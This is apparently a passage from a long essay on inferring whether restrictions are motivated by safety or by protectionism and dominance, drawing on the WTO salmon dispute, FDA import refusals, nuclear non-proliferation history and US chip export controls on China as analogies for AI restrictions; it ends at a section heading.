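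Australia also argued that salmon might carry many other diseases on its list. The panel held that two products are comparable if they share even one disease of concern. Otherwise a government could escape comparison by listing so many diseases that no other product carried them all. Anyone restricting a technology could do the same by describing the danger in such detail that only their rival's product fits.

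### From unequal treatment to disguised protection

Canada had to show more than unequal treatment to win. Earlier in 1998 the Appellate Body had ruled on a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe still allowed two other growth-promoting drugs, and the Appellate Body accepted that this difference was arbitrary. But it found no evidence, in the structure of the European rules or elsewhere, that they were a disguised restriction on trade.

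In the salmon case, the panel relied on six signs that it said were persuasive only together. The WTO's Appellate Body kept five of them.

| Sign the panel relied on | What the Appellate Body decided |
|---|---|
| Australia had no good reason to treat salmon more strictly than bait and ornamental fish | Accepted it as a warning, not as proof |
| The difference was large, with a ban on one side and open trade on the other | Accepted it as a separate sign |
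| Australia had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment | Accepted it as a strong indication |
| The two sets of rules discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Rejected it, because it repeated the first sign |
| The quarantine service reversed its 1995 draft without explaining why | Accepted it, though not as sufficient by itself |
| Australia seemed less strict about fish moving around inside the country | Accepted it, but gave it little weight |

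Including the rejected sign would have counted the same evidence twice, because any arbitrary difference in protection already means that two products get different treatment. Australia argued that the size of the difference was redundant too, but the Appellate Body disagreed. Its view makes sense, because a careless government could easily end up with slightly uneven rules, but carelessness is a harder explanation to accept for a total ban on one product alongside almost free entry for another.

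The reversal between the two reports comes closest to evidence of motive. Australia said it had received new information, for example about how prawn viruses spread, and had reconsidered the uncertainties and the possible damage to sport fishing. The panel's scientific advisers all said no new relevant science had appeared between the two reports. Canada said Tasmanian salmon producers had "lobbied furiously" against the draft and hired a firm to get it overturned. Australia answered that lobbying is normal in a democracy and that nobody should infer motives from it. The panel concluded only that the decisive reason for the reversal "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" to protect the industry from imports.

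The weak internal controls concerned EHN, a fish disease that occurred in Victoria but not in Tasmania. Australia let fish products move freely between the two states. It explained that EHN isn't serious in salmon and that little fresh salmon travelled to Tasmania anyway. The panel never decided whether Australia had a double standard, so this sign counted for little.

Neglect could explain several of the signs. Australia admitted that its control of fish diseases at home was "in its infancy". An agency that had worried about trout since 1975 but had never dealt with bait or goldfish would have produced the same uneven rules and weak internal controls without wanting to protect anyone's profits. So those signs are less independent than they look. But neglect can't explain why the agency changed its mind about salmon when it had just studied it closely and recommended letting it in.

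Even the reversal can be explained without protectionism. One of the scientific advisers thought the final report reached "a political decision, following public consultation", and the public included anglers worried about trout as well as farmers worried about prices. The evidence that protectionism motivated the 1996 decision is therefore fairly strong but not conclusive. The evidence that it motivated the original ban in 1975 is much weaker, and the Appellate Body saw the ban's origins as irrelevant when it considered the reversal.

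Australia's later conduct is weak evidence of its motive. Its quarantine service responded to the ruling in July 1999, according to *Australia*, the foreign ministry's page on the dispute. *Dispute Settlement* (2000), a letter to Canada's ambassador to the WTO, confirms a May 2000 agreement on the conditions for releasing fresh, chilled and frozen salmon from Australian quarantine. Australia changed its rules because it had lost the case, and a government with either motive might have done that.

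### Design instead of intentions

The panel's remark about domestic pressures was unusual, because trade adjudicators mostly avoid discussing what officials wanted. The WTO's Appellate Body explained why in *Japan – Taxes on Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), a dispute over Japan's lower tax rates for shochu, a spirit made mainly in Japan, than for competing spirits such as whisky and vodka. It ruled that a tribunal does not have to sort through legislators' many reasons for a tax. The tribunal can usually tell whether the tax protects local producers from the tax's design, including the size of the gap between rates. The Appellate Body also declined to adopt an "aim-and-effect" test, which would have required complainants to show a protective purpose as well as a protective result.

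There are good practical reasons for this. The government under suspicion holds most of the records and can choose which ones to release. A government will also probably find it easier to obey a ruling that its tax is lopsided than one that its ministers lied.

The salmon case shows why a tribunal shouldn't simply infer a government's aim from its rule, either. Australia said it wanted to reduce the risk to "very low levels" but not to zero, yet its ban allowed no risk at all from uncooked salmon. The panel had presumed that a country wants no more protection than its rules provide. The Appellate Body called this a mistake, because it confuses an objective with the instrument chosen to reach it. If observers always infer the aim from the measure, every measure will seem to suit its aim perfectly. The Appellate Body allowed a panel to infer the aim from the measure only when a government describes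 its aim too vaguely to test, so that governments can't escape trade rules by being vague.

Critics of the focus on design can object that a well-designed rule may hide a bad purpose. The salmon ruling allowed for this. The panel said its finding on unequal treatment concerned only the difference between the rules, not whether the salmon ban was too strict. Australia could have removed the difference by also banning bait herring and goldfish. It would then have treated the fish equally while still protecting Tasmanian salmon farmers.

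But the disguise would have drawn complaints from pet shops and from commercial bait users, who were extremely dependent on imports, according to an Australian task force. Treating products equally would be much weaker evidence of a safety motive if the extra restrictions fell on products that nobody at home buys or sells.

A government can also adopt an even-handed rule and then apply it unevenly. A tribunal that read only the rule would miss this. Someone has to look at thousands of individual decisions to find it.

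### Shipments refused at the American border

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether foreign food, medicines, cosmetics and medical devices may enter the country. It can refuse an import that merely "appears" to break the rules, whereas it must prove that a domestic product breaks them before blocking it. Inspectors sometimes send a sample to a laboratory, but they usually examine the goods at the port, relying mainly on how they look and smell.

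Grundke and Moser (2019), in *Hidden protectionism?*, asked whether inspectors use this freedom to protect American producers when the economy is weak. They had some reason to suspect this. For example, the United States kept out Mexican Hass avocados for 79 years because of pests, even though its own agriculture department officials had repeatedly certified Mexican growing areas as free of them.

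*Hidden Protectionism?* (Grundke and Moser 2016), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in detail. It matches the FDA's list of refused shipments with US import statistics for 93 product groups from 170 countries between 2002 and 2014. The period includes the financial crisis and its aftermath. US unemployment averaged 5.3 percent in 2002–2007 and 8.3 percent in 2008–2012.

Inspections roughly doubled, from under 140,000 in 2008 to almost 280,000 in 2011. Refusals rose too, and later fell along with unemployment. Refusals of products from poorer countries were 4 to 6 percent higher in the crisis years than expected from the rest of the data, while refusals of products from rich countries (OECD members in the early 1990s) did not increase significantly. New regulations don't seem to explain the pattern, because it remained after Grundke and Moser accounted for the changes in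 standards that the United States had reported to the WTO.

They then estimated how much trade the refusals prevented. A simple comparison gives a silly answer, namely that refusals *increase* imports. This happens because the FDA inspects more closely when imports of a product are growing, so refusals and imports rise together. Grundke and Moser instead followed each country's exports of each product over time, using an equation of this form:

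log imports this year = a × log imports last year + b × log imports two years ago + c × log(1 + refusals last year) + adjustments for the year and for each country and product

To separate the effect of refusals from the effect of growing trade, they predicted refusals from earlier refusals and, in some versions, also from European countries' food-safety alerts. These alerts serve the same purpose as rainfall in Koopmans's crop market. A batch of bad shrimp may alarm inspectors in both Hamburg and New Orleans, but an inspector in Hamburg has no reason to protect shrimp farmers in Louisiana.

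For poorer countries, c was about −0.2, so 10 percent more refusals meant about 2 percent fewer imports the next year. Refusals made without laboratory analysis caused this drop, which was largest in the crisis years. They had no significant effect on imports from rich countries. The share of inspections that included a laboratory analysis fell over the last few years of the data, although the FDA had more money and inspectors.

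Grundke and Moser estimate that an average poorer country loses $2.8 billion when refusals rise by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary. They multiply a loss of about $175 million per product group by 16 product groups. Lower imports in one year also reduce imports in later years, so the long-run loss is about 1.8 times as large, or $5 billion.

These dollar figures look too high. According to the same paper, poorer countries together sent the United States about $250 billion of these goods a year. That is an average of less than $2 billion for each of the 147 countries, and the average country can't lose more than it sells. The figures might make sense for a very large exporter such as China, but the percentage estimate is more reliable.

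### Other explanations for the refusals

Goods from poorer countries may simply be more dangerous. Lab Manager's *Food Imported from Low-GDP Nations Poses Higher Safety Risks, Study Finds* reports research that reached this conclusion after adjusting refusals for the volume of trade. A constant difference in danger would explain why poorer countries always face more refusals, but not why the gap grew in a recession, unless their goods also became more dangerous at that time.

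Grundke and Moser reply that the quality of American imports didn't fall during the crisis, citing research by other economists. This is only partly reassuring, since a study of overall import quality may not detect salmonella in a particular shipment. Their European data are better evidence. Within a given group of products, changes in European refusals and warnings did not significantly explain changes in American refusals. If the goods had become more dangerous, inspectors on both sides of the Atlantic should have noticed.

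A bigger problem is that Congress gave the FDA more money and authority after 2008. More inspectors will find more bad shipments, whatever their motives. Grundke and Moser acknowledge that unemployment, the FDA's budget, the number of inspectors and the number of inspections all rose together, too closely to include in the same regression. The model of the restrictor has the same difficulty, because nobody can infer a motive while danger and rivalry move together. A larger budget doesn't obviously explain why the extra refusals fell on poorer countries, but it might if the FDA sent its new inspectors to the ports and products with the worst records.

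They also consider whether inspectors worked harder in the recession because they feared losing their jobs. They doubt it, since inspectors worried about their jobs would have had no reason to focus on poorer countries. They guess instead that industry lobbying works better in a crisis and that the United States avoids provoking rich countries, which can retaliate more forcefully. But they say they cannot identify the exact mechanism.

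In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, Grundke and Moser add that China and Russia seem to have lost the most from refusals during the crisis and Ukraine the least, which roughly matches American diplomacy at the time. The economists found this pattern by removing one country at a time from the data and checking how the estimate changed. They acknowledge in a footnote to the working paper that the changes were not statistically significant, so the pattern is too weak to rely on.

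A more direct test would compare refusals across products. If inspectors were protecting American businesses, refusals should have risen most for goods whose American producers were losing sales, and hardly at all for goods that no American company makes. Better shipment data would also help. Food Safety News' *More refusals were headed to produce aisles than fish counters* (2016) quotes the researcher Bovay, who found that refusals broadly follow the volume of imports but that the data for a more precise analysis did not exist.

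Grundke and Moser describe their results as consistent with hidden protectionism, not as proof of it, and that is about right. A protectionist inspector would have the most freedom when refusing shipments without laboratory tests, but an honest inspector would also refuse a container of visibly rotten fish without testing it. The timing of the refusals and the difference between rich and poor countries make protectionism a more likely explanation, but the growth of the FDA's budget leaves a lot of doubt.

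### From fish to AI

Some of these methods would work for AI restrictions. An observer can look for the equivalent of bait herring, something at least as dangerous that the restrictor doesn't restrict. Suppose a government bars foreigners from an AI model because it is good at hacking, but lets a domestic company release an equally good hacking model for anyone to download. The government would have to justify the difference, and pointing out that the first model has other dangerous abilities wouldn't be enough.

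Drafts are valuable for the same reason as in the salmon case. If a government's technical staff recommend allowing a sale and the government then refuses it, an observer should ask what new evidence emerged in between. Records of individual decisions could reveal uneven enforcement, particularly if officials refuse more export licences without technical review when domestic companies are losing customers. But AI restrictions involve far fewer decisions than the FDA's thousands of refusals a year, and governments often keep licence decisions secret.

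The comparison of risks is much harder to apply to AI. The salmon panel could rank three kinds of fish without full assessments because decades of documented outbreaks had led its advisers to broad agreement. Researchers have no such record for the worst dangers of frontier AI, and they disagree about whether some of those dangers are real. A restrictor accused of ignoring an equal danger can therefore nearly always reply that the dangers aren't equal. Narrower abilities are easier to compare because testers can give two models the same hacking tasks. An observer should look for unequal treatment there first.

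A herring carries the same virus whoever imports it, but the danger of an AI chip depends partly on who owns it and what they want to do with it. A government can therefore treat two buyers of the same chip differently and still be acting for safety, though a government that wants dominance can also claim that one buyer is more dangerous than the other.

Nobody thinks Australians would be in danger if Canada became better at producing salmon, so a food-safety rule that tightens when local producers are struggling looks suspicious. Under the lead-as-safety argument, however, a rival's progress in AI is itself a danger, so an AI restriction that tightens when a rival catches up is weaker evidence of a dominance motive.

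## Nuclear restrictions from the Baruch Plan to the India waiver

Another country's atomic bomb can be a danger in itself, so nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI than salmon. An American official who wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb in 1946 may have feared an attack on Chicago or wanted the United States to remain the only country with the bomb. At the time, outsiders could only guess at the motive. The US government has since declassified many of its nuclear records, and some Soviet ones are open too, so historians can check those guesses against what officials told each other in private.

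### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After that, they believed, only an international agreement could protect anyone from the bigger bombs to come. Their thinking shaped the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*, the report proposed that a single international body own the technology and develop its peaceful uses, but it did not propose outlawing the weapons.

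The financier Bernard Baruch turned these ideas into a formal American proposal and added punishments. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium and thorium. The Authority would run the plants that made bomb material and distribute those plants around the world. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, which its experts would need to understand in order to recognise a secret project. Countries could keep their research reactors under licence.

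International ownership would also make inspection easier. If governments could lawfully run plants that could make bomb material, an inspector who found one would have to work out what it was for. Under Baruch's plan, any such plant outside the Authority's control would itself be an "unambiguous danger signal".

Baruch considered punishment the central issue. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

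Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how only after all countries had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Until then it would release information in stages, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report had also suggested.

### The Soviet reply

Within days the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which a ban came first and the details of control could follow. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, quoted the proposal in a telegram as an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) gives the Soviet objection that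 the plan's governing body would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority.

Prudence could explain why the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs. A promise not to build bombs is easy to break in secret. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union had cheated, Stalin would have had the only ones. Baruch said that before giving up "winning weapons" a country needs "more than words to reassure it".

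The Baruch Plan makes equal sense as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. While the Authority took shape, other countries would open their mines and laboratories to foreigners and abandon any bomb projects, and the United States would keep its bombs. The United States would also have a large say in when the controls had become "adequate", so it could put off giving up its bombs indefinitely.

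The order of steps the Soviets proposed is just as ambiguous. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, so under a ban it would have given up nothing at first, while the United States would have lost its entire advantage. But a Soviet official who cared only about preventing atomic war might also have wanted to begin with the bombs that existed. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, which we would expect under either motive.

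Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would eventually have taken over American plants too, which suggests a concern for safety, since a government that wanted only to stay ahead would be unlikely to offer that. However, a government risks little by making an offer it expects the other side to refuse. Moscow could have tested American sincerity by accepting, or by bargaining for a fixed date on which the United States would begin to dismantle its bombs. Baruch had left some room for such bargaining by saying that the treaty should specify the stages and the transitions between them. But he also made the American promise subject to "our constitutional processes", which meant that the Senate could still have rejected the treaty.

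Soviet records suggest that Moscow wasn't trying very hard to find out what the United States would do if Stalin agreed to a deal. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. This weakens the case for reading the Soviet proposal as a sincere attempt at disarmament. Because Stalin didn't agree, Washington never had to decide what it would do. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

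### What the Gilpatric Committee told the president

China became the fifth country to test a nuclear bomb in October 1964. President Johnson had to decide how hard to try to prevent a sixth, and his officials disagreed. Some experienced diplomats thought it was most prudent to give the bomb to friendly nations, according to a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009). Johnson put the question to ten advisers under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. They began with different opinions but unanimously concluded that the United States should try much harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

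The secret *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* of January 1965 begins with the danger that new arsenals, "however primitive", would complicate the balance with the Soviet Union, make neighbouring countries more suspicious of each other and eventually threaten the United States directly. In the next paragraph the committee warned that as more countries got the bomb, "our diplomatic and military influence would wane". It expected Americans to feel strong pressure to retreat into isolation to avoid being drawn into a nuclear war, but thought "millions of American lives" would be at risk even if the country did retreat.

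The committee thought the United States would lose influence because getting involved abroad would become so dangerous. It therefore did not treat danger and influence as competing reasons. Someone who cared only about American lives or only about American power could have signed the report, though it discusses the danger at much greater length.

The committee's advice about friendly countries is more revealing. It admitted that Indian or Japanese bombs might be tempting as a counterweight to China's, but rejected them because Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and then perhaps Germany. It also wanted Britain to merge its nuclear force into a joint Atlantic one that could not fire without American consent, and it opposed American help for French tests. This advice rules out the crudest dominance motive, beating the communist countries by any available means. But an ally with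 its own bomb needs the United States less, so a government that wanted to keep control of its allies would also have opposed their bombs.

The committee also recommended limits on the United States itself, reasoning that other countries would not forgo nuclear weapons forever while the superpowers raced. It proposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, an end to making material for bombs, and a freeze on the missiles and aircraft that carry them, with cuts of perhaps 30 percent. Willingness to accept limits is usually good evidence of a safety motive, but it is weaker evidence here because the United States was well ahead in 1965, and a freeze followed by equal percentage cuts would have kept it ahead.

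American politicians knew that arms control could work this way. According to *The Well-Read Wonk*, the blog Arms Control Wonk's review of Francis Gavin's essays on nuclear strategy, President Kennedy won the Senate's approval for the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests by arguing that it would extend American superiority. He may have believed this or just been saying what senators wanted to hear.

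Gilpatric's committee wrote its secret report for President Johnson, not for Moscow or voters, so it had less reason than Baruch to posture. But it was trying to persuade Johnson, and advisers choose arguments to suit their reader. Johnson restricted the report to a small circle, and the government never formally issued the directive that would have carried it out. The report is therefore good evidence of what ten well-connected men thought, but only indirect evidence of why the government later acted.

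Other papers from the period are less candid. Elisabeth Roehrlich, in a collection of reviews of recent work on nuclear history (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*), points to background papers in which the Johnson administration boasted that every administration since the war had worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The papers left out Atoms for Peace, the American programme that had helped other countries acquire civilian nuclear technology and arguably brought some of them closer to a bomb.

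### Inhibition, collusion or fear of war

The historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been a goal of American strategy in its own right since 1945, as important as containing communism or opening markets. The United States pursued it with treaties, alliances, sanctions and even preventive military action, and did so against "friend and foe alike". Gavin gives two purposes, protection from nuclear attack and freedom of action. In a passage that *The Well-Read Wonk* quotes, he writes more bluntly that the United States wished to stem the "power-equalizing effects" of nuclear weapons and to "preserve its dominant power".

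Nuclear weapons are "power-equalizing" because a small country with a few bombs can deter a much bigger one from attacking it, so the country with the strongest conventional forces loses the most when bombs spread. Bell (2023) argues that American power gave the United States the means to prevent proliferation and also strengthened its motive for doing so.

Gavin's evidence includes US pressure on friendly countries. The review forum describes research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who used declassified documents to study Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. In each case Washington first tried to stop the country from building a bomb. When that failed, it settled for a promise not to test or declare the weapons, so that other countries would have less reason to build their own.

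The American arsenal is better evidence of the desire for freedom of action. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes how the United States accepted rough numerical equality with the Soviet Union around 1970 and then spent enormous sums on accurate missiles, missile defence and ways of tracking Soviet submarines. To deter an attack, a country needs weapons that can survive one, but it doesn't need the ability to destroy the other side's weapons first. That ability made Soviet leaders doubt that their own deterrent would last. The spending looks like a search for advantage, but destroying a missile before launch also protects the city it was aimed at, and Gavin thinks Washington wanted to escape vulnerability as well as constraint.

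*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) focuses on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Some scholars call the treaty a grand bargain, because these countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament in return. Others call it a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. In Coe and Vaynman's game-theoretic model, the treaty works only if it is both.

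Coe and Vaynman argue that most countries would willingly give up nuclear weapons if they could trust their neighbours to do the same. The superpowers would have to coerce the few that cheated, which is feasible only while cheaters are few. They would also have to act together, because if the United States punished its clients while the Soviet Union let its own clients arm, the United States would fall behind. Coe and Vaynman call this arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made it work to the detriment of other countries. They support the theory with documents from the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or broke it.

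Their explanation of the timing bears most directly on motive. They argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. Then France began to defy Washington and China to defy Moscow, and both superpowers learned how much trouble a "newly obstreperous" nuclear ally could cause. On this account, the main change was in the superpowers' control over their allies.

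The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the same review forum, thinks the change was mainly meant to prevent war. While the United States was beyond the reach of Soviet missiles, it could share nuclear weapons with its European allies at little risk to itself. By the early 1960s a nuclear war in Europe could destroy American cities, so every additional government able to start one was a danger. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger vivid to both governments. Nuti thinks the Soviets worried most about West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one would bring "the danger of World War III".

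Soviet missiles improved in the same years that France and China became difficult allies. Fear of war and fear of losing control over allies both predict a treaty in the late 1960s, so its date doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Nuti's account seems to better explain why the superpowers cared so much about Germany in particular, while Coe and Vaynman better explain why Washington and Moscow had to act together.

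The exceptions are better evidence of motives than the treaty itself. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", although the programme had become no safer. The Soviet Union similarly refrained from criticising India when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. By then West Germany had accepted the treaty, and India was a useful counterweight to China.

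Nuti concludes that more urgent strategic aims took priority over non-proliferation when the two conflicted. Rabinowitz and Miller reply that Washington never stopped trying to limit the damage, and their documents support this. These positions are compatible, because a government can sincerely fear the spread of nuclear weapons and still tolerate some of it to get something it wants more.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its exception for India

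India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied under lax safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The main exporting countries responded by meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear sales, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's own account, *Why was the NSG created?*, explains that it was formed because buyers had been found to be able to misuse technology meant for peaceful purposes.

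The private record largely matches the public one. In the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), State Department advisers warn that new nuclear powers, or "even subnational groups", could threaten the United States with nuclear violence. Here, officials clearly tightened a restriction because they had learned something about the danger.

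By 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers' Group's guidelines allowed nuclear sales only to the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear powers and to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear sites. India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998, didn't qualify. On 6 September 2008 the group adopted by consensus a statement based on an American draft, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allowed members to sell India nuclear fuel and equipment for inspected civilian sites, but India's military sites stayed closed to inspectors.

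According to the statement, India had promised to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, keep the technology for making bomb material away from countries that lacked it, and bring its export controls into line with the group's. It had also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, but none of these commitments limited the number of bombs it could have.

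The danger does not seem to have fallen since 1974. India had a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others, but that record wasn't new, and nor were some of its promises. Ashton Carter (2006), in *Assessing the India Deal*, told the Senate that a UN resolution already required India to control its nuclear exports, so that on paper it had "sold the same horse a second time". The danger may even have risen a little. Carter noted that a shortage of uranium had held back India's nuclear programme. If India could import fuel for its power stations, it could use more of its own uranium for bombs.

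But the relationship between the two countries had changed a great deal. In March 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, told the Indian prime minister that the United States wanted to "help India become a major world power". Her department added that it fully understood the military implications, according to Dawn's *The empire shifts* (2005). The nuclear deal followed in July. That month an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2005) described the new friendship with India as a success with major implications for "the future balance of power in Asia". Forty years earlier, Gilpatric's committee had wanted to support a larger role for India in the United Nations only if it stayed without nuclear weapons.

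Carter, who later became defence secretary, described the deal as a trade: "Washington gave on the nuclear front to get something on the non-nuclear front." He thought the United States should expect, first, a potential counterweight to China in return. Still, he thought a partnership with India might well justify the nuclear concessions, and he advised Congress not to renegotiate.

Rice (2006), in *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, gave the waiver's critics a serious answer. She told senators that the old policy had failed. It hadn't stopped India from building bombs or testing them in 1998, and it had isolated India from the rules that everyone wanted it to follow. The new agreement would let inspectors into sites they couldn't otherwise enter. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the UN's nuclear inspectorate and had no stake in American power, supported it. India was also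 a stable democracy and, unlike Iran and North Korea, wasn't violating its obligations to inspectors.

A government that cared only about safety could have accepted all of this, since there is little point in a restriction that no longer prevents anything. But the rule was also meant to influence other countries. Carter worried that governments tempted to build nuclear weapons would conclude that they would eventually be forgiven, and that China would now feel freer to sell to Pakistan, and Russia to Iran, though he thought the damage was manageable. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

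The form of the waiver also counts against the safety explanation, because the group made an exception for India alone when it could have listed conditions that any country outside the treaty might meet. Pakistan would probably have failed such conditions anyway, because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. But by making an exception for one country instead of setting general conditions, the group gave other countries a reason to become useful to Washington rather than to behave well. The 2025 American rule that sorted countries into tiers for AI chips raises the same question of whether a country gets better access because it is safer or because it is a friend.

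Six governments in the suppliers' group objected to the exception for India, and the peace organisation WILPF complained that the United States had put "strong-arm pressure" on them. According to Sood, India's later attempt to join as a full member led to a stand-off at the group's June 2016 meeting in Seoul.

The most likely explanation for the waiver is that the strategic relationship changed, and that the Bush administration thought the harm to non-proliferation was small enough to accept. By 2005, then, the United States was willing to lift the restriction in return for something other than safety. This doesn't mean that the 1974 restrictions were a cover for another motive, since different people made the two decisions, more than thirty years apart.

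### What outsiders could have worked out

The archives haven't settled the argument about motives. *Beyond Deterrence*, by Gavin, attributes this partly to the unusual secrecy of nuclear decisions, the detached language officials use about them even in private, and the great difficulty of separating nuclear policy from the Cold War. Gavin and Nuti know the same records but disagree about the motives. Still, the records make it hard to argue that American officials invented the danger for the public, since they also warned each other about it in secret, or that they were indifferent to American influence.

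A careful observer could have reached much the same view from public events. The United States openly opposed French nuclear weapons, which showed that it wanted more than an advantage over the communist bloc. It also kept building nuclear missiles after asking most of the world to forgo nuclear weapons, so safety from nuclear war was not its only aim.

An observer would have learned most about motives from cases where a strategic relationship changed but the nuclear danger didn't. The United States publicly aided Pakistan after 1979 and publicly courted India in 2005, and both times it relaxed its opposition to a nuclear programme that was as dangerous as before. Cases where the danger changed but the relationship didn't are harder to find. India's 1974 test comes close, and suppliers responded by tightening their rules, as a safety motive would predict.

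Exit conditions would also have helped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons could have refused to extend it until the nuclear powers disarmed further. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states and won an indefinite extension without conditions. A government would have wanted this extension if it sincerely feared the treaty's collapse, or if it wanted to keep its own weapons without having to bargain over them again.

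Officials' public statements were most useful as evidence of motive when they didn't suit the officials' case. Rice was defending a deal that critics considered a gift to a nuclear-armed state, so she had a strong reason to present it as a victory for non-proliferation. She did make that argument, but she listed it last among the benefits and told the senators that the deal would "first and foremost" deepen the partnership with India.

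Some motives would have stayed hidden from any observer, because a list of restricted reactor parts could not have revealed them. Declassified papers on the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group suggest that Kissinger, then secretary of state, acted partly out of concern about proliferation. According to the National Security Archive, he was equally keen to stop his own officials from "charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

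## US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

If the nuclear records are any guide, historians will wait decades for the secret papers on American chip controls. Until then, observers have to rely on speeches, published rules and dates. Washington has revised the rules often since 2022, so observers can at least check whether the danger, the rivalry or something else had changed before each revision.

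### The end of the sliding scale

For years the United States aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, so it let them buy more advanced products as its own improved. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" approach in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said that in advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

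That sentence is close to a pure statement of the dominance motive, since Sullivan names no danger in it and no point at which the lead would be big enough. He also said, however, that competitors turn American technology "against us or their own people". His focus on competition is unsurprising, because he was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition. He didn't mention accidents or AI systems escaping human control.

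After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies cut off Russia's supply of chips. Sullivan said this had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and he concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. So part of what changed in 2022 was that officials came to see export controls as more effective. A government that makes that judgment will tighten its controls whether it cares about safety or dominance.

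The Commerce Department published its first large set of chip controls three weeks later, on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies them on grounds of military power and human rights. The Bureau, which runs American export controls, said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its citizens. It also cited an intelligence estimate that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. These dangers are specific, but all of them come from what the Chinese government might do on purpose. The rule appeared almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few officials were worrying about AI systems that nobody could control.

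The restriction reached much further than those grounds. Officials would presume refusal for nearly every licence application for the listed chips, so a Chinese hospital that wanted to analyse X-rays faced the same presumption as a missile laboratory. The Bureau cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, which makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up. This is a good reason for a broad rule, because chips are small and easy to resell, but it would also justify restricting almost any useful product.

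The human-rights justification does worse on whether similar countries are treated alike. Many governments use AI to watch their citizens, but the new chip licence requirement initially singled out China. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes how the government extended the controls a year later to the other countries under an American arms embargo. Those countries are mostly adversaries and places at war, so the list fits a concern about weapons or smuggling much better than a concern about surveillance.

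The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) called the rule part of a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed in his speech. In a later ChinaTalk interview, *Jake Sullivan*, he called competition with China "a defining feature of modern geopolitics". This does not make the military grounds insincere, since the October 2022 rule served both military and competitive purposes.

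### A line drawn around one chip

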